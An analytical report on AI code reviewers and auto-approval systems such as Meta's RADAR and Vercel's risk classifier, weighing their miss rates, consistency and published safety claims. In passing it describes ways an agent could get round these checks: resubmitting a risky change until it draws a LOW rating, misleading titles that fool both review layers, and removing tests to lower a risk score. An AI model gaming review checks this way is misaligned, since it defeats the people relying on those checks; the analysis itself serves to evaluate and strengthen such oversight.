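A system with several reviewers has to turn their findings into one decision. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinating model, which removes duplicates and judges how serious each finding is. The system can approve or block a change. Cloudflare's engineers had first given one model a general request to find bugs. It produced vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended adding error handling where it already existed.

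North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes a different arrangement at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. More than a dozen specialised AI reviewers report findings, each with a severity and a confidence score, and ordinary code turns these into a decision. The same findings therefore always lead to the same decision, and engineers can test the code like any other program. Changes to authentication, secrets or the approval rules need a person, whatever the reviewers report. This is a better design than letting a model make the final decision, although the code can't respond to a defect that no reviewer reported.

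A full review by Rewind's system costs about 73 cents per pull request on average, nearly 14 times as much as one risk rating at Vercel, and some large pull requests cost over $12. To save money and avoid endless new objections, the system by default checks only whether an updated pull request resolves the earlier findings. If the author's correction introduces a new fault, the system can miss it unless someone requests another full review.

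### How many defects AI reviewers miss

A model may recognise that a change affects the login code without being able to tell whether the new code works. Most published measurements test the second, harder skill, so they are more relevant to Intercom's approach than to Vercel's.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI reviewers on the kind of fault that automated checks miss in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They collected 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. They classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later check of every label. Three Claude models released in 2026 then reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the whole codebase and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

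The table shows the share of wrong patches that each reviewer accepted:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% |

In most settings, the reviewers rejected only two to four of the 35 correct patches, so they missed far more faults than they invented. Shen and colleagues estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. If incoming patches are wrong at that rate, about 9% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort are still wrong, roughly half the rate before review.

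For 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the stricter tests may have checked behaviour that the original request did not require, so some of the accepted patches may have been acceptable. An AI model identified those 32 cases, and no person checked its judgement. The patches were also bug fixes in a complicated framework, which are harder to assess than a change to a button's colour. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose tool relies on AI review, but their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard does little to serve the company's interest.

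*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a defect that someone later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers rather than control merges.

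Their results don't show that people would have done better. The original reviewers would score zero on this set, because every defect in it had already got past whatever review the project gave it. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, were also older than the best current ones. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) instead tested eight models on issues that human reviewers had raised in 350 pull requests. Given only the changed lines, the models detected 15% to 31% of those issues. All eight did worse when given more of the surrounding code, though an agent that looks up only the files it needs might not.

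The result for Gemini Code Assist also shows why teams shouldn't judge a reviewer by how many of its comments people accept. Stark reports that engineers at Ona accepted 88% of their agent's comments, which led the team to ask whether it could approve some changes outright. A high acceptance rate means the comments are usually worth reading, but it doesn't count the defects the agent missed, which are the ones that matter when its approval replaces a person's.

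### Answers that vary between runs

Vercel's 8% miss rate could arise in two ways, which would need different remedies. The model might have an 8% chance of rating any security change LOW each time it reads it, or it might always rate the same 8 in 100 LOW.

If the model's errors vary randomly between runs, requiring a LOW rating in two separate runs reduces the miss rate to 0.64%. But an agent that keeps resubmitting a risky change until it gets one LOW rating has a 34% chance of succeeding within five attempts. A team can prevent this by keeping a HIGH rating in place until a person removes it. If the model makes the same errors in every run, repeating the assessment has no effect.

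The evidence on whether a model gives the same verdict when a review is repeated is mixed. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort, and none of the verdicts changed. With such a small sample, the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as about 16%. Dautovi and Wu found that their tool's verdicts could change between identical runs. They also had two people label 25 pull requests, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance. Judgements of this kind may have no settled right answer to measure the model against.

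A model's individual findings seem to vary more between runs than its overall verdict. *SWR-Bench* (2025) compared five runs of one model and found that only 27 of its correct points appeared in all five. The code in a system like Rewind's always treats the same findings the same way, but it may receive different findings from one run to the next. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) names unstable results as a central weakness of AI reviewers and proposes controlling some steps of the review with ordinary code.

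Small differences in the code can matter too. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) made over 10,000 variants of real code without changing its behaviour. Five tools that revise code in response to review comments became up to 45.3% less consistent. These tools don't rate risk, but the result is a reason to test whether a risk classifier gives the same rating to a restructured version of the same change.

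Text in a pull request may also sway the model that reads it, though not the fixed conditions.

### Changing the model

Replacing the model can change which code gets merged, even if the written rule stays the same. Ona treats a new model as a material change to its policy, and North lists, among the risks that Rewind assessed, a model upgrade that worsens the system's judgement without anyone noticing. Stark writes that a team could swap the model and "the system still works". That may be true of the procedure, but the new model might not approve the same changes.

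Shen and colleagues' results show how much reviewing decisions can differ between models given the same instructions. Switching from Opus to Haiku, both at medium effort, cuts the average cost of a review from 9.5 cents to 0.4 cents. However, Haiku accepts 35 of the 55 wrong patches, compared with 26 for Opus, and rejects 7 of the 35 correct ones, compared with 2.

Changing the effort setting should require the same approval as changing the model. Lowering Opus from medium to low effort increased the number of wrong patches it accepted from 26 to 37. At low effort, it accepted 18 patches without using its reasoning step at all, and 6 of those were wrong.

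A team can detect such differences by keeping a set of past changes with known answers and comparing the old and new settings on all of them. It should count false lows separately, since a new model could score better overall by sending fewer harmless changes to people, even while missing more dangerous ones. Vercel's engineers already add confirmed misclassifications to their test set.

### Mistakes that the writer and reviewer share

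A model that reviews or tests its own code may repeat the misunderstanding it had when writing it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family judge code so similarly that together they miss nearly as many defects as either would alone.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by one model with reviews by two, using 150 errors planted in 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, ten of which were code. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The two models still tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 64% together, given what each found alone.

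It isn't clear how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Song also matched findings to errors with an automatic method that nobody checked by hand, and the documents were in Korean. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom Song cites, found that larger and more accurate models make mistakes that are more alike, so a second model's review may become less independent as models improve.

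Reviewing its own code doesn't help every model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, review and revise their own programs. Codex's programs improved and Claude's got worse, probably because Claude had already corrected most of the errors a reviewer could find while it was writing, whereas Codex had left more to catch. In some cases, the second pass replaced correct code with faulty code.

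These results also apply to panels of specialised agents. Intercom's engineers compare their system to a dozen experienced colleagues reading the same change, but colleagues have different training and have seen different failures, while agents that run on one model differ mainly in their instructions. Separate instructions can stop a reviewer from overlooking a whole subject, such as security, but they can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Vercel's classifier runs on Gemini, so it has some independence when another company's model writes the code.

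## Combining rules, a risk score and a model at Meta

Meta runs fixed rules, a risk score and a model reviewer one after another, and an AI-written diff normally has to pass all three to land without a human reviewer. Adams and colleagues described the system, called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in May 2026. The longest path through it, for diffs written by Meta's own coding agent, has six stages:

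| Stage | What it reads | What stops the diff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source | Whether a person or a bot wrote the diff, and which bot | Nothing; this stage only chooses the route |
| 2. Eligibility | The past results of the agent's instructions, and how many diffs they have landed that day | A poor record, a full daily quota or a place on a denylist |
| 3. Static rules | Where the code belongs and which reviews it requires | Code in an excluded area, or a bot that Meta hasn't vetted |
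| 4. Diff Risk Score | The code change and facts about it | A score above the threshold |
| 5. Model review | The code change | Any sign of risk, or too little confidence |
| 6. Delay | Nothing | A person who rejects the diff in time |

A diff that fails at any of stages 2 to 5 goes to a human reviewer. As in Bob's checklist, a good result at one stage can't make up for a bad one at another, so the order of the stages doesn't affect which diffs pass. Running the cheaper checks first saves money, because the language model then reviews only the diffs that pass them.

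### Records and daily caps for each source

Many of the bot-written diffs come from RACER, an agent that does routine work such as removing unused code, fixing linter warnings and writing tests. Engineers instruct it through runbooks, prepared prompts that each describe one kind of change. When Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

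RADAR evaluates each runbook on its own results over the previous 60 days. The runbook must have caused no incidents, and engineers must have reverted few of its diffs and rejected few in review. It must also have landed a minimum number of diffs. Adams and colleagues don't give that minimum, which matters because incidents are rare. About 0.17% of diffs in Meta's 2023 data caused one. A runbook with that average rate would have an 84% chance of landing 100 diffs without an incident, a 43% chance of landing 500 and a 3% chance of landing 2,000. A clean record over 100 diffs is therefore weak evidence that a runbook is safer than average. Reverts and rejections should reveal a bad runbook sooner if they are more common than incidents.

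Each runbook has its own record. Adams and colleagues note that if two runbooks make identical changes and only one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other proceed. The record also reflects the language model that carried out the runbook. If Meta upgrades the model, the previous 60 days of results come from the old one. Ona treats a new model as a change to its merge policy, but Adams and colleagues don't mention resetting a runbook's record.

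Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 diffs up to 2,000 for runbooks with established records. The cap limits how many faulty diffs can land before somebody notices the fault. If that takes three days, a runbook capped at 10 will have landed at most 30 faulty diffs, while one capped at 2,000 may have landed up to 6,000. A fault is less likely in a runbook with a long clean record, but it would do much more damage there.

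Some runbooks can never land their own diffs, because they have caused incidents or because they target sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", so that people continue to review changes to the test infrastructure. A runbook's name is a crude proxy for what it edits, since one called "repair flaky checks" could edit the same files.

The static rules then exclude open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on companies' financial reporting) and any code that requires additional reviews. However, the open-source machine-learning project PyTorch has adopted GreenLight, an open-source counterpart to RADAR, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). GreenLight lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers.

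### What the risk score predicts

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024), the first paper on the score, says that Meta records an incident when a core function of a product fails and users have no way around it, when many customers report the same critical issue, or when there is a serious problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing. A low score doesn't mean that the code is correct, because a diff that misaligns a button or makes a file harder to maintain may never cause an incident.

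Meta developed the score for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when a failure would be especially costly. At first, the company stopped nearly all changes during a freeze. Later, experts listed the file paths they considered dangerous, and only changes to those paths needed special permission. In *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (2025), Mockus, Abreu and colleagues compared these lists with two statistical models on past diffs. Each method stopped the same share of diffs, 27.3%:

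| How to choose the 27.3% of diffs to stop | Share of incident-causing diffs among them |
|---|---|
| At random (expected) | 27.3% |
| Experts' lists of paths | 38% |
| Model that scores each file | 56% |
| Model that scores the whole diff | 60.8% |

This is the most direct evidence available on how well path lists identify risk. Compared with chance, the experts did only about 1.4 times as well and the diff model 2.2 times as well. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the experts, because it counts every incident equally and they may have listed the paths where a failure would be worst. Engineers may also have taken more care with code they knew to be dangerous.

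The diff model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a change and converts the total into a probability. The strongest predictors were whether a file in the diff had been involved in an earlier incident, whether the code belonged to a core service and how much code was involved. Diffs with more reviewers and better-tested files had higher predicted risk. Mockus and colleagues explain that engineers give risky code more tests and reviewers, but this doesn't remove all the risk. For the version in use, they looked for other predictors because they didn't want to suggest that a developer could make a diff safer by removing its tests. An agent rewarded for low scores might also learn to remove tests.

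The regression couldn't read code. It might flag a diff that only added comments because the same file had once caused an incident, and it could miss a dangerous line in a file with a clean history. Abreu and colleagues therefore trained language models to produce the score, in the following way:

1. They took a model that Meta had already trained on its code and past diffs.
2. They showed it each diff's title, code changes and test plan, which lists the commands the author ran to check the change.
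3. They added a 1 if the diff had caused an incident and a 0 if it hadn't, and trained the model to predict that digit.
4. For a new diff, they read off the probability that the model assigned to a 1 and used it as the score.

The training period ran from January 2022 to May 2023 and contained 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 had caused an incident. Because incidents were so rare, a model could have been right almost every time by always predicting 0. Abreu and colleagues avoided this by training on a sample with five harmless diffs for each harmful one. They then tested the models on 181,052 later diffs in their natural proportions, including 305 that had caused incidents:

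| Share of diffs flagged as riskiest | Incident-causing diffs caught by the regression | Caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Meta's labels are unusually good because its engineers investigate every incident and record which diff triggered it. Purushothaman and Perry had to infer that a change was faulty from later fixes to the same lines.

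These figures describe an earlier version of the score, which Meta has continued to develop. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) describes a fine-tuned Llama model that reads both the code and facts about the diff, and it lists 19 uses. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) covers one at the opposite end of the risk scale from RADAR, in which Meta assigns an extra reviewer to the riskiest 5% of diffs. A diff's author can also clear the warning with a plan for undoing the change safely, or override it by giving a reason. In a randomised trial on over 15,000 such diffs, the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%.

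An imperfect risk score is safer to use for adding reviewers than for removing them. The diffs in the 2022 and 2023 data had normally gone through human review, so the score estimates how often reviewed diffs cause incidents, but RADAR uses it to select diffs that nobody will review. If reviewers caught most of the mistakes in some kind of change, that kind would have few past incidents and a low score, and it would become more dangerous without review. Meta could reduce this problem by retraining the score on diffs that landed without review, though Adams and colleagues don't say whether it has.

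### What P5, P20 and P50 mean

RADAR compares a diff's risk score with a percentile cutoff. Only the safest 5% of diffs qualify at P5, the safest 20% at P20, and the safest half at P50.

For code freezes, Meta's engineers set such a threshold by scoring the diffs from the past three to six months and finding the score that separated the desired share from the rest. For example, if they sort 1,000 past diffs from safest to riskiest, the 200th diff's score becomes the P20 threshold, and a new diff qualifies if its score is no higher. If the mix of diffs later changes, so does the share that qualifies. With many simple agent-written edits, half of all new diffs could qualify instead of the intended fifth.

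A percentile also doesn't correspond to a fixed level of risk. The safest 5% of changes to payment software may still be riskier than most changes to help pages. This is a reason to let each organisation within Meta choose its own threshold, as RADAR does, but an organisation needs to know the actual incident rate below the threshold to choose well.

Adams and colleagues report that the score can, for example, catch 60% of the diffs that cause incidents by flagging 10% of all diffs. If the incident rate is still about 0.17%, about 170 of every 100,000 diffs will cause an incident. The 10,000 flagged diffs contain 102 of these, so about 1 in 100 flagged diffs causes an incident. The other 90,000 contain the remaining 68, or about 1 in 1,300.

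That example describes the riskiest tenth of diffs, but RADAR's thresholds depend on how well the score identifies the safest ones. The 2024 paper offers a better guide. Its best model placed 88.5% of the harmful diffs in the riskier half, so 35 of the 305 were in the half that a P50 threshold would pass. About 1 in 2,600 diffs in that half was harmful, roughly a quarter of the overall rate of 1 in 600. Meta's papers don't give equivalent figures for P5 or P20.

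A team without Meta's records could still build a risk score. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes one at Amazon's Prime Video that uses only the changed code, because the company replaces its services so often that their history goes out of date. On held-out data from 2024, 93% of the changes it flagged had caused incidents, and it flagged 79% of all the changes that had. About 5% of Prime Video's changes cause incidents. If the held-out data had the same rate, about 1 in 90 of the changes it didn't flag was harmful, even though its results look much better than those of Meta's score. The researchers planned to test the model during live events without letting it control deployments.

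### When the model reviewer accepts a diff

Adams and colleagues add a model reviewer because the static rules can't tell what the code does. The model sorts every change in the diff into categories:

| Counted as safe | Counted as a risk |
|---|---|
| Refactoring that leaves behaviour unchanged | Large structural changes |
| Removing unused code | Bugs or faulty logic |
| Adding tests, logging or defensive checks | Security weaknesses, such as exposed passwords |
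| Formatting, comments and documentation | Slower performance |
| Tidying imports and updating static resources | Code that would take a lot of effort to review |

The model can accept a diff only if every change belongs to a safe category, the model finds no risk and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. This is stricter than Vercel's classifier, which returns LOW when it finds no evidence of danger. At Meta, a person would review a new schedule for reminder emails, because that change doesn't fit any of the safe categories.

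However, Adams and colleagues also describe a looser rule in their account of the process for bots, where the model can accept a change in behaviour if it judges the change correct and low-risk enough. The email schedule could then land without a human reviewer. The two rules may apply to different versions of the automated reviewer, but they would let quite different diffs through.

Even the strict version depends on the model putting each change in the right category. A new logging line counts as safe, but it can write a customer's email address to a file that many employees can read. Code that looks unused may still run when another program calls it by name. The model has to catch these exceptions, and AI reviewers missed many problems of this kind in the published tests.

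The confidence requirement is hard to assess because Adams and colleagues don't explain how the model produces the number. Abreu and colleagues had chosen not to ask a language model to write out a risk score, since it might not use the same scale from one diff to the next. Newer models may be more consistent, and Meta could check its incident records to see whether an "8" means less risk than a lower number.

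Adams and colleagues also write that the model lets RADAR approve diffs that static checks might flag, such as a large but trivial refactor. This seems to conflict with their rule that a diff must pass every layer, under which the model can't override a static check. They may mean that the model allowed Meta to leave out crude static rules. The static rules they list for bots don't limit the number of lines or files, unlike those at Ona and Vercel.

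The score and the model reviewer are also more likely to make the same mistakes than they used to be. The old regression used facts such as a file's incident history, so its mistakes had little to do with how a language model reads code. Now both layers use language models that read the change, so a misleading title or an unusual coding style that makes a dangerous diff look routine could mislead both. The score still has the advantage that Meta trained it on what caused incidents.

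### The delay before landing

RADAR waits for a period that Meta can adjust before landing an approved bot diff, and a human reviewer can still reject the diff during that time. Adams and colleagues don't say how long the wait usually is or how often reviewers use it to reject a diff.

The delay helps only to the extent that people look at the waiting diffs. If a runbook produces 2,000 diffs in a day, spending one minute on each would take about 33 hours. Reviewers are more likely to catch a problem that affects many diffs at once. If one of the first diffs to land causes an error, the team may be able to stop the rest before they land.

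### One change on four routes

Not every diff goes through all six stages. Meta has three routes for bots and one for people, and the differences between them are easiest to see with a single task. Suppose a company's code calls a function that sends notifications to customers in 400 places. One call looks like this:

```python
notify(user, "Your weekly summary is ready")
```

A new version of `notify` requires a third argument, `urgent`, which controls whether the customer's phone makes a sound. Until now, every notification has been silent. The team wants to update all 400 calls, each in its own diff.

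An engineer writes a codemod, a deterministic transformation that adds `urgent=False` to every call so the notifications stay silent. Another engineer reviews the codemod and approves its changes as a class. All 400 diffs can then skip the risk score and the model reviewer.

**An AI-generated transformation.** The team wants some notifications to make a sound, so a language model reads each message and chooses `True` or `False`. It wrongly chooses `True` for the weekly summary, which would wake customers at night. Each diff has to pass the static rules, the risk score and the model reviewer separately. The strict version of the reviewer's rule sends this diff to a person because it changes behaviour. It also sends every other diff with `True`, including the correct ones. Under the looser version, the model reviewer has to recognise that a weekly summary isn't urgent.

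**An agent runbook.** The team writes the same instruction as a runbook for RACER. A new runbook has no track record, so people must review its diffs until enough have landed. After that, each diff has to pass the same three layers as an AI-generated transformation. With a cap of 10 a day, the 400 diffs would take 40 days to land, which gives customers time to complain about the first few wrong choices. With a cap of 2,000, they could all land on the first day.

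When an engineer edits the weekly summary call by hand, she needs an eligible role and must belong to a team with an on-call rota, so that somebody is responsible if the change fails. The automated checks must be in an allowed state, and the diff can't contain certain phrases or touch certain files. If the diff also passes the risk score and the model reviewer, she may merge it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, which the paper doesn't list, to decide whether to waive the later review too. Although approval is automatic, she still decides whether to merge and can wait for a human reviewer first.

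The table compares the routes, using the thresholds that Adams and colleagues report for one organisation and its partners in the case of bots, and the default for human authors:

| | Deterministic transformation | AI-generated transformation | Agent runbook | Human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Meta vets in advance | The codemod | The codemod's configuration | The runbook | The author's role and experience |
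| Risk threshold | None | P20 | P20, or P50 for trusted runbooks | P5 |
| Model review of each diff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60-day record | No | No | Yes | No |
| Daily cap | No | No | Yes | No |

The strictest threshold applies to people and the loosest to an agent. This makes sense because a trusted runbook makes one narrow kind of change and has a record of making it safely, whereas an engineer's next diff could make any kind of change. Much of the code on the human route also comes from AI. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers use AI tools for diffs they submit under their own names, so a developer who submits an agent's work this way has to meet the P5 threshold.

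The second column looks like a weak point. AI-generated transformations can vary from one diff to the next, as an agent's work can, but they have no rolling record or daily cap. Meta requires a history of safe landings before it admits an automated source to RADAR, but if the source gets worse afterwards, the checks on individual diffs have to catch it.

### When one approval can cover many changes

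Meta is right to approve only deterministic codemods as a class, since approving a language model's instructions doesn't determine what each diff will contain. But an approved codemod can still be wrong, because some of the 400 places may call a different function that is also named `notify` and doesn't accept a third argument. The codemod will repeat that mistake wherever the same situation occurs, and this route has no daily cap to slow it down. The reviewer therefore needs to look at unusual cases as well as typical ones, and a team would do well to run the codemod on a small part of the codebase first. The approval should also lapse if someone edits the codemod, since the reviewer read only the earlier version.

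For repetitive work such as editing 400 calls, the distinction also suggests asking an agent to write a codemod that makes the edits, rather than having the agent make them itself. A person then reviews perhaps 50 lines of code, and the 400 resulting diffs need no further judgement. This works only if every choice follows from a fixed rule. Adding `urgent=False` everywhere meets that condition, but deciding which messages are urgent doesn't, unless the team first lists the urgent ones.

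### An organisation that bypasses the risk score

Adams and colleagues report that one organisation within Meta, which they call OrgA, has set its risk threshold for bot diffs so loosely that it effectively bypasses the score and relies directly on the model reviewer. Elsewhere they report that OrgA uses P50 for trusted runbooks and P20 for other bots. The two accounts may describe different periods, since RADAR lets organisations adjust their thresholds.

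Meta also first used the score in OrgA, to let low-risk diffs land during code freezes. Adams and colleagues don't explain why OrgA stopped relying on the score for bots. One possible reason is that the score and the model reviewer now draw on much the same material, so OrgA may have found that the score mostly stopped harmless diffs.

The 2024 results give a rough idea of how much risk removing the threshold could add. In that test, diffs in the safer half caused incidents at about a quarter of the average rate. If bot diffs follow the same pattern, removing a P50 threshold makes the diffs that reach the model reviewer about four times as likely to be harmful. Unless the reviewer catches a larger share of the additional harmful diffs, the incident rate among landed diffs also rises about fourfold. The static rules and the limits on runbooks still apply at OrgA, but the model reviewer is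 the only remaining layer that examines what the new code does, and Adams and colleagues don't report how many harmful diffs it misses.

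## What the published results show about safety

Adams and colleagues compare reverts and incidents among the diffs that RADAR handled with those among Meta's other diffs. Vercel and Intercom have also published results. Stark reports results for Ona, and *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports results for Customer.io.

| Company | Bad outcomes | Changes counted | Comparison | Period |
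|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 0 reverts | 671 low-risk changes that skipped review | 2 reverts in 513 low-risk changes that people reviewed | Not given |
| Meta | Reverts at 1/3 and incidents at 1/50 of the comparison rate, without counts | 535,290 diffs that RADAR reviewed | Diffs outside RADAR | Not given |
| Intercom, pilot | 0 reverts | Over 100 AI-approved changes | None | Not given |
| Intercom, wider rollout | Not given | 497 changes that AI wrote and approved | None | 4 weeks |
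| Intercom, by author | Reverts of 0.53% (backend) and 0.22% (frontend) | AI-written changes, number not given | Human-written changes: 5.39% and 2.00% | Not given |
| Ona | Not given | 4,149 merged changes | 1,316 merged changes before the new policy | Two periods of 4 weeks |
| Customer.io | 0 production incidents | Over 500 AI-approved changes | None | 3 months |

The companies reported all these figures themselves. Vercel sells the agent that approves its changes, and Ona sells the review automation that Stark describes. Meta, Intercom and Customer.io don't have that commercial interest, but companies are less likely to write about experiments that went badly, so the published results are probably better than typical ones.

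### Vercel's 671 unreviewed changes

Finding no reverts in 671 changes doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, a range for a proportion that still works when the count is very small. For zero reverts in *n* changes, its upper end is

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84) = 3.84 / 674.84 ≈ 0.57%.

Two of the 513 reviewed changes were reverted, a rate of 0.39% with an interval from about 0.1% to 1.4%. The two groups' intervals overlap, so the data don't show which group did better. If review made no difference to reverts, there would still be about a 19% chance of both reverts falling in the reviewed group.

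Vercel's engineers conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference". That is accurate, but only a large difference would be measurable with samples of this size. Combining the two intervals puts the effect of skipping review between 1.4 percentage points fewer reverts and about 0.25 points more, which would be one extra revert in every 400 changes. The repository receives a little over 400 pull requests a week, so the 1,184 low-risk ones probably cover three or four weeks. At that pace, about 10,000 changes a year would skip review, and the data can't rule out about 25 extra reverts among them. The reviewed group had two reverts. The unreviewed group would have needed about a dozen, more than four times the reviewed rate, for the difference to be significant on a standard test.

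Incidents matter more than reverts and are rarer. In the safer half of the diffs that Abreu and colleagues used to test Meta's risk score, about 1 in 2,600 caused an incident. At that rate, 671 changes would have a 77% chance of causing none. Three or four weeks is also a short time for hidden faults to surface.

Vercel's limits for stopping the experiment were loose. One was a revert rate above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%. The usual rate includes high-risk changes, and 5.1% is about 13 times the rate among reviewed low-risk changes. The engineers also mention a much stricter safety threshold of 1%, and the upper limit of 0.57% is below that.

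The comparison is still the best in the table, because the same classifier had rated both groups LOW. But engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and someone who feels unsure about a change has more reason to ask. If the reviewed changes were three times as likely to be faulty and reviewers caught two-thirds of the faults, both groups would end up with the same revert rate, even though review had prevented many reverts. However, some teams asked for review because they like working that way, which would make the groups more alike.

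People also left no comments on 70% of the 513 low-risk changes they chose to review, so only about 150 received written feedback. If approvals without comments accomplish little, as Vercel's engineers believe, the experiment mostly compared unreviewed changes with changes whose review had little effect.

Vercel reports that reviewers formally requested revisions to 0.9% of low-risk changes. If that share refers to all 1,184, it comes to about 11 changes, which is roughly 1 in 50 of those that people reviewed and about five times the number of reverts. Some of the objections may have been about style, but if the unreviewed group contained the same proportion of changes that a reviewer would have objected to, about 14 such changes merged without an objection.

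Deployment rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, though the fall could easily be chance over such a short period. Vercel traced none of the rollbacks during the experiment to an automatically approved change. Only one rollback followed an incident. It involved a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had rated HIGH and a person had then approved. Reviewers therefore don't catch every fault, but this one high-risk change doesn't show how many they would catch in low-risk changes.

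The title of Vercel's post puts the share of pull requests that skipped review at 58%, which doesn't fit with Vercel's other figures. If people reviewed 43% of the low-risk changes, at most 57% of all pull requests could have skipped review, even if every one had been low-risk. The 58% figure may describe a later period.

### Why selected changes look safer at Meta

RADAR selects diffs that it predicts will be safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than the rest whether or not anyone reviews them. This effect can be large. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of diffs contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate is then 6 times the average (60/10) for the riskiest diffs and 0.44 times the average (40/90) for the others, a 13.5-fold difference.

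Sorting the diffs is enough to produce this gap, even if people review both groups equally well. The first row of the table gives the incident counts calculated earlier for 100,000 diffs. The second row shows what the counts would be if dropping review for the safer group doubled its incidents.

| | Incidents in the riskiest 10,000 diffs | Incidents in the other 90,000 | Rate in the safer group, relative to the riskier one |
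|---|---|---|---|
| People review both groups | 102 | 68 | 1/13.5 |
| People review only the riskier group | 102 | 136 | 1/6.75 |

In the second row, dropping review has caused 68 extra incidents. The company could still truthfully report that its unreviewed diffs cause incidents at about one-seventh the rate of reviewed ones.

Meta's actual ratio of 1/50 is more extreme than 1/13.5, but RADAR also selects diffs more strictly than this example does. It applies several layers of checks, and many of its diffs come from bots that do routine work. The ratio is therefore good evidence that RADAR can find safe diffs, but it can't show what would have happened if people had reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that diffs were not randomly assigned to RADAR and that differences between the groups could affect the results. They also report that the ratios are far too extreme to be chance,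 but a significance test can't show whether the review process or the choice of diffs caused them.

The denominator is also a problem. Adams and colleagues count reverts and incidents out of the 535,290 diffs that RADAR reviewed, although it landed only 331,720 of them. Some of the others may never have landed, and those couldn't have caused harm. If every revert and incident came from the diffs RADAR landed, the rates among those would be 1.6 times as high, a little over 1/2 for reverts and about 1/31 for incidents. If some came from diffs that RADAR had passed to people, these rates would be lower.

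Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents either. If about 0.17% of other diffs still cause incidents, a rate 50 times lower would mean roughly 18 incidents among the 535,290 diffs. According to a footnote, experts examined every incident and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". The experts probably meant that a reviewer would have missed the faults too. Read literally, though, the phrase could mean only that no reviewer had noticed them, which must be true of any diff that landed without a reviewer.

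Under the first reading, the footnote matters more than the ratios because it concerns what review would have added. People who know how a failure happened tend to find the mistake obvious, so hindsight should have made the experts more inclined to think a reviewer would have caught it. But the paper doesn't explain how the experts decided, and their judgement doesn't cover faults that never became incidents.

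Adams and colleagues also conclude that Meta could relax its risk threshold from P25 to P50 without making RADAR less safe. They report that RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs afterwards, but they give no earlier approval rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. They report revert and incident ratios for all 535,290 diffs together rather than separately for each threshold, so the ratios could hide an increase in incidents after the change.

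They also report that RADAR reduces the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%.

### What Intercom, Ona and Customer.io compared

Intercom reports a tenfold difference in backend reverts between AI-written and human-written changes, but this doesn't show how changes that skipped human review compare with those that received it. Intercom's engineers attribute the low rate to code that went through their automated approval, but they also report that agents drive over 93% of pull requests and that only about 19% merge without a human reviewer. If the revert figures come from a similar mix, people approved roughly four-fifths of the AI-written changes they cover.

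The human-written changes are also an unusual comparison group. Once agents write nearly all the code, the few changes people still write may be urgent repairs or work an agent failed to do. Intercom doesn't define its revert rate, and the definition could greatly affect the comparison. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a pull request labelled as AI-written was about 6.7 percentage points less likely to be a revert itself, after they adjusted for its author, month and size. If a company counted the reverts each group opened, instead of each group's changes that were later reverted, it would find a large gap simply because people open most of the reverts.

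Intercom provides much less evidence on automatic approval itself. None of 100 changes was reverted, but the Wilson interval for the revert rate still extends to 3.7%, and the company gives no revert count for the 497 changes that followed. It reports that downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled. Downtime measures harm more directly than reverts do, but the fall came during a nine-month programme that changed much else about how the company works.

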